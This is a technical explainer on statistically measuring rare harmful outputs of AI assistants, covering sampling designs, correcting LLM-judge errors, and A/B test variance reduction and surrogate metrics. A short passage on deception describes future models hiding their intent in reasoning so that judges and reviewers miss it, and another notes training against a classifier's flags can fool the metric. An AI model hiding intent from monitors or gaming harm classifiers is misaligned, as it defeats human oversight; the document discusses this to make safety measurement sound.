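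Platforms also find rarer categories harder to measure. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the company uses stratified or random samples, and at least two people review every item. It could still only say that terrorism content and suicide and self-injury content each made up "at most 0.05%" of views on Facebook. That limit is more than ten times the rate of self-harm turns that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT.

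### Twenty thousand labels for an assistant

Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 turns is harmful, and that 20,000 turns can be labeled. A uniform sample gives a relative standard error of 1 ÷ √2, or 71%. Suppose also that a classifier that needs little compute flags 1% of turns, and that these include 80% of the harmful ones. Then 80 in 10,000 flagged turns are harmful, compared with 0.2 in 10,000 of the others.

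Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each group and combines the results by the size of the groups:

estimated harm rate = 0.01 × (harmful share of flagged sample) + 0.99 × (harmful share of unflagged sample)

This is inverse-probability weighting with only two probabilities. Each group contributes *W*²*S*² ÷ *n* to the variance, where *W* is its share of traffic, *S* the standard deviation of its labels and *n* the number of labels it gets. The total is smallest when *n* is proportional to *W* × *S*, which is called Neyman allocation. For a rare harm, *S* is roughly the square root of the group's harm rate, so Neyman allocation is then the same as Li and colleagues' rule.

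| Labels for flagged turns | Labels for unflagged turns | Harmful turns expected | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (proportional to traffic) | 19,800 | 2 | 70% |
| 3,300 (optimal) | 16,700 | 27 | 38% |
| 10,100 (half the budget uniform, half flagged only) | 9,900 | 81 | 46% |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 152 | 141% |

The optimal split is as precise as a uniform sample of 70,000 turns, although five sixths of the labels still go to unflagged turns. The split in the last row finds 76 times as many harmful turns as a uniform sample, but its standard error is twice as large. It leaves only 1,000 labels for 99% of the traffic, so a single harmful turn among them would add 99 per 100,000 to the estimate, almost ten times the true rate.

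The first row shows that proportional allocation hardly helps when harm is this rare. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend it as a starting point, but they studied preferences and the accuracy of citations, where both outcomes are common. They found that unequal allocation can reduce the error more, but can also increase it when the scores are confident and the human labels still vary.

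Neyman allocation also requires knowing the standard deviation in each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, by Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon (2026), describes this as generally infeasible because estimating the standard deviations takes many labels. Its method allocates labels to groups by size and oversamples risky items within each group. On a breast cancer dataset, oversampling alone, using a poor score, did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining it with allocation by group size reduced the squared error by about 40%. The combined method wasn't always best, though, and the lowest error rate in the tests was 0.44%, 44 times the harm rate in this example.

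Li and colleagues protect against poor risk scores by mixing risk-based with uniform sampling, in a proportion estimated from data. A fixed mix also limits the error. If half the labels go to a uniform sample, every turn's chance of selection is at least half what it would be under uniform sampling, so the standard error is at most √2 times that of a fully uniform sample, however misleading the scores are. In the example, this half-and-half mix raises the relative standard error from 38% to 46%.

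A developer that measures every day can also use earlier labels to set the next day's allocation, but it should fix the sampling probabilities before seeing that day's labels. When Liu and colleagues used a first batch of labels to allocate the rest and then pooled both, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time on one dataset.

### How harm that the flag misses limits the gain

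If the flag covers a share *f* of turns and catches a share *c* of the harm, the relative standard error under optimal allocation is approximately

[ √(*fc*) + √((1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)) ] ÷ √(*np*)

where *n* is now the whole label budget and *p* the overall harm rate. The second term comes from harm that the flag misses, and in the example it is five times as large as the first. A flag that covered only 0.1% of turns and still caught 80% of the harm would reduce the error from 38% to just 34%, and no flag that misses a fifth of the harm can bring it below about 32%. A flag that covers 1% of turns and catches 99% of the harm brings it down to 14%, which would otherwise take about 500,000 labels.

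These figures describe the spread of estimates over many samples, but any one sample can be misleading. With the optimal split and the 80% flag, there is a 71% chance that none of the 16,700 labeled unflagged turns is harmful. The estimate then includes only the flagged harm and is about 20% too low on average. If one of those turns is harmful, it adds 6 per 100,000 to the estimate, more than half the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because the low and high estimates average out to the true rate over many samples.

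If a sample of unflagged turns contained no harmful ones, a standard confidence interval would be far too narrow. By the rule of three, finding no harmful turns among 16,700 unflagged ones only shows that their rate of harm is below 18 per 100,000, which is higher than the true rate for all traffic. Pooling 30 days of labels would yield about ten harmful turns that the flag missed, enough to estimate how much harm it misses overall.

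The 99% flag is even harder to verify. It leaves one harmful turn per million among the unflagged turns, and the optimal design labels only about 10,000 unflagged turns. Confirming a rate that low would take 3 million labels with no harmful turns among them. A developer who allocates labels on the assumption that the flag catches 99% of harm therefore can't use those labels to check the assumption.

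### From posts seen many times to conversations seen once

Pinterest samples by views, so popular items get more of its labels. Each of an assistant's responses has only one view, so *C* is 1 for every turn and only the risk score can make some turns more likely to be labelled than others. This makes it more important for the classifier to use the response as well as the prompt, because harmful responses can follow safe prompts.

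The classifier doesn't always have to score all the traffic. If 1 in 10,000 turns is harmful, a random sample of ten million turns contains about 1,000 harmful ones, and drawing labels from that sample instead of from a billion turns adds a relative error of only about 3%. But if the rate is 1 in 10 million, the sample contains only about one harmful turn. For harms that rare, the classifier has to score billions of turns, or the developer has to sample outputs from the model itself instead of from traffic.

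Filtering by user also changes each conversation's probability of selection. For a study of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. If such a filter keeps one random conversation per person, each conversation from someone who appears five times in the sample has a one in five chance of being kept. The unweighted result is then an average over users. Weighting each kept conversation by the number of conversations its user had in the sample gives a rate per conversation.

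Privacy rules can leave some conversations with no chance of being selected, as with the temporary chats missing from OpenAI's sample, and no weighting can recover the harm in them. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't base a risk score on a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI explains that labs usually can't share real conversations with outside researchers because the conversations are private, so those researchers can't draw and label their own samples.

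Risk-weighted sampling is also more intrusive than uniform sampling, because it deliberately picks out conversations about suicide, delusions or crime. Pinterest's system samples posts and doesn't use viewers' identities, but a conversation with an assistant may reveal who wrote it. A language model can do most of the reading, although people still have to read some of those conversations to check its labels.

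## How do labelling mistakes distort a rare rate?

A correctly weighted sample still gives the wrong rate if the judge mislabels the turns in it. Recall is the share of harmful turns that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless turns that it flags wrongly. Flags come from both groups, so

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 10 in 100,000 turns are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 turns, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The measured rate is 109 per 100,000, almost eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false. If the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises by only 8%, to 118 per 100,000. Detecting that rise in an A/B test takes about 2.2 million turns per arm, compared with 235,000 for a judge that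 makes no mistakes.

Missed harm distorts a rare rate much less than false positives do. As Dobi and colleagues point out, a recall of 90% lowers the measured rate by 10% of the true rate, however rare the harm is. The relative error from false positives is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true rate, so it grows without limit as the harm gets rarer. For the judge in this example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 1%, and at any lower true rate the measured rate is too high.

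Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The judge in the example is right about 99.9% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that current judges are about 96% accurate on a classification task, but only 57% to 70% accurate on the ambiguous items. Even the overall figure implies an error rate of about 4%, which is about 400 times the harm rate in the example.

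### Subtracting the expected mistakes

If both error rates are known, solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (109 − 100) ÷ 0.899, or 10 per 100,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. They tested this method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data.

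Wins are far more common than rare harms, though. For a rare harm, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in one of them has a large effect. If the false positive rate is actually 0.1% but the developer believes it is 0.09%, the corrected rate is 21 per 100,000. If the developer believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative.

Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge measures the rate more precisely than the same human labels would on their own. For a rare harm and a recall of 90%, the judge's false positive rate must be below about 72% of the harm rate, or 7 per 100,000 in the example. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for that benchmark, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

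Even with a better judge, the same problem returns for rarer harms. Suppose the harm rate and the false positive rate are both 1 in 100,000. A 20% error in the false positive rate then shifts the corrected harm rate by about 22%. Estimating the false positive rate to within 20% (one standard error) takes 25 false positives, which means reviewing a random sample of about 2.5 million turns. But that sample would also contain about 25 harmful turns, enough to measure the harm rate equally well without the judge.

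### Having people review the flags

Running the judge first makes most of that reviewing unnecessary, because every false positive is among the turns it flags. In a two-stage design, the judge reads all the sampled turns and people review only those it flags. In the first example, the judge flags about 1,090 of a million turns, and the reviewers confirm about 90. The confirmed rate is 9 per 100,000, which is the true rate times the judge's recall.

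If recall is the same in both arms of an A/B test, and people review the judge's flags, detecting a doubling of the harmful-output rate takes about 262,000 turns per arm. People have to review only about 600 flags in total. Without this review, the test would need more than eight times as many turns.

But measuring recall still requires a sample of unflagged turns. In the example, the judge misses one harmful turn per 100,000. If people review 100,000 unflagged turns and find no harm, the rule of three puts the rate of missed harm below 3 per 100,000, so recall could still be as low as 75%. Testing the judge on a collection of known harmful turns takes less work, but someone already found those turns, so they may be easier to recognise than harmful turns in live traffic.

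Judges can have poor recall. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, compares several judges with human labels. Three of them missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, in one case by about twenty to one. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing many of the violating responses. Leaving out such responses would lower the measured rate, so a developer should send them to human review.

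Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when harm is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students did even worse, because a vote favours the most common answer, which was wrong. In the two-stage example, only 8% of the flags are true, so reviewers who missed half of the true ones would halve the estimate. Trained reviewers may do better than students. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by making half of the practice images positive instead of a fifth, so mixing known harmful turns into the reviewers' feedback may help.

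False alarms matter more in the unflagged sample. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 harmless turns as harmful adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimate, which is as large as the true rate. Few of these turns are labelled harmful, so a second person can check every one that is.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many machine labels with a small trusted sample. The judge labels all the turns, and people also label a random sample of them:

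estimated harm rate = judge's rate on all turns + average of (human label − judge label) in the sample

A harmful turn counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so each false positive in the sample subtracts 1 from the sum and each missed harmful turn adds 1. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey statistics of the 1970s. Like Yue and Vance's estimate, this one is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, provided the human labels are correct.

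Its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance. With *m* human labels, a rare harm and practically unlimited machine labels, it is about

(false positive rate + rate of missed harm) ÷ *m*

An estimate from human labels alone has a variance of about the harm rate divided by *m*. PPI therefore improves on it only if more than half of the judge's flags are correct. In the first example, PPI's variance is ten times that of the estimate from human labels alone.

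A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. For a rare harm, the best weight is roughly the share of flags that are true, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The share of the variance that PPI++ removes is about

recall × share of flags that are true

In the example, this is 0.9 × 8%, or about 7%. The table gives the number of human labels needed for a 95% margin of error of ±20% at a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 and a recall of 90%. Estimating the rate from human labels alone would take 960,000 labels.

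| False positives per 100,000 harmless turns | Share of flags that are false | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 12 million | 9.7 million | 890,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 1.3 million | 1.1 million | 550,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 225,000 | 192,000 | 182,000 |

The middle row is close to a general limit that *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites from earlier work. If the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correcting its labels can at most halve the number of human labels required. To save more than half of the human labels when estimating a harm rate, the judge must make mistakes less often than the assistant causes harm, which gets harder as the assistant gets safer.

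Most published tests are on common outcomes. Chen and colleagues used human labels for 10% of their Chatbot Arena data, and their 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The lowest rate in their simulations was 10%. At 10 per 100,000, a human sample of 20,000 turns contains about two harmful ones, too few for intervals that rely on the normal approximation. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) use earlier labels to choose which item to label next. They find that the standard variance estimate for their method is sometimes too small when labels are limited, and they add a correction.

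*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) explains that PPI also works with stratified samples, because it only requires every item to have a known, positive chance of being labelled. Reviewing several thousand flags and a random sample of unflagged turns removes most of the noise from false positives. Even with the poor judge in the first row, reviewing about 96,000 unflagged turns this way would give roughly the same standard error as 960,000 human labels alone. But that sample would contain only about one missed harmful turn. If it contained exactly one, the exact interval for missed harm would extend to almost 6 per 100,000, and the total harm rate could be as high as 15 per 100,000.

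### When the judge's mistakes differ between arms

If the judge has the same error rates in both arms of an A/B test, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). Mistakes then shrink the effect slightly and add noise, but on average they can't create an effect or reverse its sign.

This changes if the judge responds to something other than harm that differs between the versions. Suppose both versions have a harm rate of 10 per 100,000, but version B writes in a blunter style that raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. The measured rates are 109 and 119 per 100,000, which is about the difference that a doubling of B's true rate would produce. If B's true rate has in fact doubled but its polite style lowers the false positive rate to 0.091%, both versions measure 109 and the comparison misses the increase. In both cases, more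 traffic narrows the confidence interval around the wrong difference without correcting it.

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) notes that judges may prefer longer answers, particular writing styles and systems that resemble themselves. A new version of an assistant may also give more borderline answers, on which judges are less accurate. Adjusting for style is risky because style can be related to what the judge is meant to measure. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length made rankings worse on two datasets where longer answers received better reference scores.

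*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the same error rates for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8.

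Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index (recall minus the false positive rate) is similar for both models. This check is far too coarse for rare harms. In the example with the blunter style, the index rounds to 0.899 in both arms, although the measured rates differ by 10 per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction, unlike PPI, stays valid when the harm rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. A developer could calibrate the judge once and reuse the result for each new version only if that condition held. A new version may change the error rates, so each arm needs its own human labels. Reviewing the flags from both arms, without telling the reviewers which arm they come from, removes false positives whatever their rate in each arm. Differences in recall take more reviewing to find. If B has twice A's harm rate, but the judge's recall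 is 90% in A and 45% in B, both arms have 9 confirmed harmful turns per 100,000. The judge misses 1 harmful turn per 100,000 in A and 11 in B, and detecting that difference requires reviewing about 94,000 unflagged turns per arm.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three language models came closer to the quality of a human reviewer than most of the single models did. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on all seven of its rating-scale datasets, judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, so they shared mistakes that a vote would not correct.

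### Pinterest's safeguards and judges that read reasoning

Pinterest has people check part of its daily sample and estimates the judge's error rates from that part, using the same weights as for prevalence. Dobi and colleagues explain that a separately collected validation set could give misleading error rates if widely seen or high-risk content is harder to judge. They also tune the judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

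Pinterest normally publishes the metric uncorrected. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge's results and people's approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. For a rare harm, the first condition means about one flag in ten is false, which a developer can check by reviewing a few hundred flags.

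After an unusual rise, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the flagged ones that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real. These checks make sense when most errors raise the rate, but expert review of flagged items can only lower the estimate. A developer of an assistant should examine unusual falls just as closely, since a fall may mean that the judge has started to miss harm.

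Switching judges can also change the measured rate of harm when the true rate has stayed the same. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and a false positive rate 6 points higher. These figures come from test sets, so they don't carry over directly to live traffic, but they are a strong reason to use one fixed judge for both arms of an experiment.

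For deception, even human review may not reveal that recall has fallen. Williams and colleagues gave their graders the assistant's written reasoning when checking for deception, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. If version B's reasoning reveals less, the judge will catch less of its deception and B will appear more honest. Human reviewers who read the same text may miss the same cases, so their labels would agree with the judge's.

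## Can variance reduction and surrogate metrics sharpen a comparison between two versions?

Even with perfect labels, detecting a 20% rise in a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 4.3 million turns per arm. Platforms can make the comparison more precise with the same traffic and labels in two ways. Covariate adjustment uses data from before the experiment to reduce noise in the comparison. A surrogate metric replaces most of the labels with a score that is easier to produce, which the platform calibrates on a labelled sample.

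### Subtracting the head start

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, but in any one experiment one of them gets slightly more of the heavy users. Suppose users in arm B sent 0.4 more messages a week than users in arm A before the test began, and 0.5 more during it. Part of that 0.5 is a head start that the new version can't have caused. CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data), which Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, subtracts it:

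adjusted difference = (*Ȳ*B − *Ȳ*A) − *θ* × (*X̄*B − *X̄*A)

*Ȳ* is an arm's average of the metric during the experiment, and *X̄* is the arm's average of a covariate that the treatment can't have affected, such as the same metric a week earlier. Random assignment gives the second bracket an expected value of zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any coefficient *θ*. With *θ* = 0.7, the adjusted difference is 0.5 − 0.28, or 0.22 messages.

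The coefficient does affect the variance. Writing Δ*Y* and Δ*X* for the two brackets, the variance of the adjusted difference is

Var(Δ*Y*) − 2*θ* Cov(Δ*Y*, Δ*X*) + *θ*² Var(Δ*X*)

This is smallest when *θ* = Cov(Δ*Y*, Δ*X*) ÷ Var(Δ*X*), and substituting that value gives

Var(Δ*Y*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between Δ*Y* and Δ*X*. The variance falls by the squared correlation, and so does the traffic the test needs.

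The reduction in variance can be large when people's habits are stable. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (Xiong, Bao and colleagues, 2021) cites a reduction of more than 45% for queries per user, using each user's queries in the week before the test. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 between queries before and during the test. Revenue is more erratic. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (Jin and Ba, 2022) analyses a LinkedIn experiment with 400,000 members, in which adjusting for past revenue alone removed about 16% of the variance. A machine learning model that also used country, industry and other attributes removed 22%.

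A harm rate per turn is a ratio, and a new version can change its denominator, the number of turns, by keeping people talking longer. In another LinkedIn experiment with this kind of ratio, CUPED removed less than 2% of the variance and the richer model removed about 12%.

Companies also differ in how they estimate *θ*. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains that several platforms fit one coefficient to all users together, which can increase the variance if the treatment affects users differently. At ByteDance, the standard error more than tripled in about 0.1% of experiments. Fitting a separate coefficient in each arm avoids this in large samples. *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice makes no difference when the arms are the same size. But it can matter when testing a new version that worries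 the developer, who will probably assign fewer users to it.

### Why rare harms leave so little to subtract

Medical trials use the same adjustment, but it helps them less when the outcome is a yes or no. In *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 50 trials and found that the adjustment reduced variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. When the software failed to return a result, the outcome was usually rare.

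For a very rare harm the gain has a low ceiling. Let *p*(*X*) be the probability that a turn is harmful given its covariates, and *μ* the overall harm rate. The covariates can explain at most a share Var(*p*(*X*)) ÷ *μ*(1 − *μ*) of the variance within an arm. Hammerschmied, Stock and Schnuerch (2026), in *Quantifying and Calibrating Precision Gain From Covariate Adjustment in Clinical Trials*, show that this share equals

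(average *p*(*X*) of harmful turns) − (average *p*(*X*) of harmless turns)

The first average can't exceed the highest value of *p*(*X*), and the second can't be negative. If turns are independent, the proportional reduction in variance therefore can't exceed the highest risk the covariates can predict. If no message, user or topic has more than a 1% chance of a harmful response, no adjustment can remove more than 1% of the variance.

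In the labelling example, 1 in 10,000 turns is harmful, and the flag covers 1% of all turns and 80% of the harmful ones. A flagged turn has a 0.8% risk of being harmful, and an unflagged turn has a 0.002% risk. The average predicted risk is therefore 0.64% (0.8 × 0.8%) for harmful turns and 0.01% for harmless ones. If the flag uses only information from before the experiment, adjusting for it removes a share of the variance equal to the difference between these averages, about 0.63%. This reduces the 4.3 million turns needed per arm by about 27,000.

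This is because the flag corrects only a small part of the chance difference in harmful turns between the arms. With 4.3 million turns in each arm, the number of flagged turns typically differs by about 290. About two of those 290 turns are harmful, and CUPED can correct for these. But the number of harmful turns typically differs by about 29, mostly because of which turns happened to go wrong among many that looked equally risky.

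The same flag was far more useful for choosing what to label, because it put more harmful turns in the sample, which adjustment does not do. For adjustment to match the 45% reduction for search queries, the risk predicted before the assistant answered would have to average at least 45% among harmful turns, and a developer who could predict failures that well would presumably prevent them.

Adjusting for a covariate can reduce the variance of a comparison by less than the share of variance the covariate explains within each arm. For example, if the old version fails mostly on medical questions and the new one mostly on legal questions, the topic predicts harm within each arm, but the two patterns can cancel when the analyst compares the arms. Hammerschmied and colleagues constructed an example in which a covariate explained 26% of the variance in both arms, but adjusting for it did not make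 the estimated difference any more precise.

### Where adjustment can still help

The ceiling applies to independent turns. When a few users receive most of the harmful answers, chance can put more of those users in one arm, and their history may reveal the imbalance. In the earlier clustering example, one user in a thousand gets harmful answers 5% of the time and nobody else gets any. With 50 turns per user, detecting a 20% rise from 5 harmful answers per 100,000 turns required about 30 million turns per arm.

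Suppose the same users remain affected, and the analyst counts each user's harmful answers over an equally long period before the test. This count has a correlation of 0.72 with the count during the test, so CUPED removes 52% of the variance and the test needs 14 million turns per arm. If the analyst knew exactly which users were affected, the test would need 8.2 million. That is only 5% below the 8.6 million needed with independent turns, and 5% is also the highest risk in the example.

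The developer must also label the past answers. With CUPED, it labels 14 million turns from before the test and 14 million during it, almost as many as the 30 million needed without CUPED, but the test exposes about half as many users to the new version. A cheap risk score for past conversations would also reduce the labelling, but it would probably predict less well than a count of actual harm. If the developer labels only one turn per user, as it might to avoid the clustering, CUPED can remove almost no variance.

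Leaving out traffic that a change cannot affect can also sharpen a comparison. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Zero to Hero* that if a change reaches 5% of users, comparing only those users and scaling the result down reduces the variance roughly twentyfold. For rare harms, the variance depends on the number of harmful turns, so the reduction depends on how much of the harm occurs in the affected turns. Suppose a developer changes how an assistant handles messages that a filter flags, and these are 1% of turns with 80% of the harm. Leaving out the other turns removes only about a fifth of the variance, but it also removes 99% of the labelling. With both reductions, detecting a 20% rise in total harm takes about 35,000 labels per arm instead of 4.3 million.

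To exclude messages that a filter doesn't affect, the developer has to run the filter in both arms and record which messages it flags. A changed answer can also affect the rest of the conversation, so the analysis has to include later turns. A new model can change every response, so no messages can be excluded.

### Scores computed on the response

A risk score computed from the response predicts harm much better than one based on the user's history, but it isn't a valid covariate because the version being tested affects the response. The expected score therefore differs between the arms, and CUPED subtracts part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

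Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses, and 90% of its flags are correct. CUPED's best coefficient is then about 0.9. If version B produces 10 more harmful turns per 100,000, the classifier flags 9 of them, and CUPED subtracts 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from the difference, leaving 1.9. The adjustment removes 81% of the effect along with 81% of the variance.

For a rare harm, the adjustment removes the same share of the effect as of the variance if the classifier catches new harm as often as old harm. That share is the recall times the share of flags that are true. A score that is too weak to bias the result much is therefore too weak to reduce the variance much. With the good classifier, the standard error falls to 44% of its original size but the estimated effect falls to 19%, so the test is less likely to detect the harm than it would be without the adjustment.

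Users' messages during the test can cause the same problem. The first message avoids this problem if the user wrote it before seeing any answer from the new version. Later messages are partly reactions to the assistant, and a warmer version might lead people to confide more.

Some experimenters accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. In 25 tests of search rankings at Airbnb, Deng and colleagues (2023) ignored the bookings that both rankings would have produced about equally, which raised the number of significant results from 4 to 8. The equivalent for an assistant would be to ignore harmful answers that both versions would probably have given. This seems riskier for harm than for bookings, because a new version may also get worse on questions where nobody expected it to change.

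### Pinterest's surrogate metric

CUPED subtracts the part of an outcome that a score predicts, whereas a surrogate metric measures only that part, which is much less noisy when the outcome is rare. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate metric that Pinterest has used in its A/B tests since January 2026. The tests track how much of what users see belongs to a given category, such as AI-generated images. Labelling a fresh sample for every arm every day would take on the order of a billion labels per category per year.

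The system instead reuses the labels from Pinterest's daily prevalence sample. It sorts content into buckets by the score of an existing model, often ten buckets of equal width, and estimates from the labels what share *P*ᵦ of the views in each bucket *b* belongs to the category. The logs show what share *c*ᵦ of an arm's views falls in each bucket. The estimated prevalence in the arm is then

Σ *c*ᵦ × *P*ᵦ

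With three invented buckets, the calculation looks like this:

| Score | Views that belong to the category | Share of views in arm A | Share of views in arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Medium | 10% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| High | 60% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Estimated prevalence | | 1.48% | 1.33% |

The surrogate shows a 10% reduction in arm B without any labelling specific to either arm. At Pinterest, the surrogate covers about 100 experiments and 250 arms a day, more than 20 times as many arms as direct labelling could cover on the same budget. For rare categories, the system merges neighbouring buckets until each has enough labels and enough positive labels.

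Pinterest has compared the surrogate with direct labelling in about 300 audits. In 92% of them, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the direct estimate. Even a perfect surrogate would fall somewhat below 95%, because the direct estimate has sampling error too. But the audits include daily checks on the platform as a whole, which use the same stream of labels as the calibration. Those checks don't test whether the calibration holds within an experimental arm where something has changed.

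One experiment did test this, by filtering out content with high scores in two categories:

| Category | Direct labels | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.61% to 2.91% (down 19%) | 3.81% to 2.78% (down 27%) |
| Second | 1.32% to 1.01% (down 24%) | 1.36% to 0.87% (down 36%) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree in sign and magnitude. But the surrogate overstated both reductions by 40% to 50%, and its figure of 0.87% lies below the direct method's 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Sampling error could explain some of the gap. Another possible cause is that the filter removed posts based on the same scores that the surrogate uses. If the posts that replaced them belonged to the category more often than their low scores suggested, the surrogate's estimate would have been too low. Training an assistant to avoid a classifier's flags could cause the same error on a larger scale.

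### Ten days with the same users

The surrogate's main advantage is that it detects small changes. In one experiment that targeted a small part of the first category, direct labels gave a prevalence of 3.83% in the control arm and 3.67% in the treatment arm, which was not a significant difference. The surrogate's daily estimates were consistently lower in the treatment arm, by 0.16 percentage points on average, a relative reduction of 4.2%.

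Calibration errors mostly cancel when we take the difference between the two arms, because both use the same calibration. In the invented example, if the true share in the low bucket is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, both arms' estimates are too low by almost 0.1 percentage points, but the difference between them changes by only 0.0005 percentage points.

To decide whether a difference is real, Pinterest's dashboard collects at least ten daily differences and applies a sign test, which counts how many days the treatment arm was higher and how many it was lower. If each day's sign were a fair coin toss, ten days would all have the same sign only 0.2% of the time. In the experiment above, the test gave a p-value below 0.001.

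But the daily differences aren't independent, because Pinterest assigns users to arms once and many of the same people return every day. If the treatment arm happens to contain more people who like gardening, it will show more gardening content day after day, even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose the fixed split of users accounts for half of the variance in the daily differences, so that any two days have a correlation of 0.5. If the differences are normally distributed, every number of positive days from 0 to 10 is then equally likely, so all ten days have the same sign in 2 of 11 experiments, or 18%. At the 5% level, which requires at least nine days of the same sign, the false alarm rate is 4 in 11, or 36%. Running the test for 30 days raises it to about 65%, because the extra days measure the same imbalance more precisely without reducing it.

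The real correlation at Pinterest may be much lower. Xu and colleagues applied the sign test to a redesigned menu icon, which should not have affected either category, and got p-values of 0.75 and 0.25. These results are reassuring, but two are too few to establish a false alarm rate. Xiong and colleagues show the danger of ignoring correlation by simulating a different test that should have kept false discoveries below 10%. Treating the daily averages as independent raised them to 17.9%, while using the true correlations kept them at 7.9%.

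A sounder method is to add up the surrogate for each user over the whole test and compute the variance between users, as for any other metric. Pinterest could check the result with A/A tests, which serve the same version to both arms and should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. CUPED would also help, since subtracting the difference that existed between the arms before the test would remove much of the lopsided split. A user's average score is probably fairly stable from week to week, unlike a count of rare harms. Xu and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

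The shared calibration is a separate problem. If the estimate for one bucket is too high and the treatment moves views into that bucket, the surrogate shows an increase every day, whatever happens to the true prevalence. Neither more days nor more users would correct this. The variance from calibration is approximately

Σ (*c*ᵦ in B − *c*ᵦ in A)² × Var(*P*ᵦ)

and it should be added to the variance between users. It is small when the arms have nearly the same mix of scores, but it covers only sampling error in the calibration, and assumes that a given score means the same thing in both arms.

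### When a new model changes what a score means

If that assumption held for assistants, the flag that covers 1% of turns and 80% of the harm could replace labels in the comparison. A 20% rise in harm would raise the flagged share from 1% to about 1.25%. Detecting that increase would take about 28,000 unlabelled turns per arm, compared with 4.3 million labelled turns for a direct comparison.

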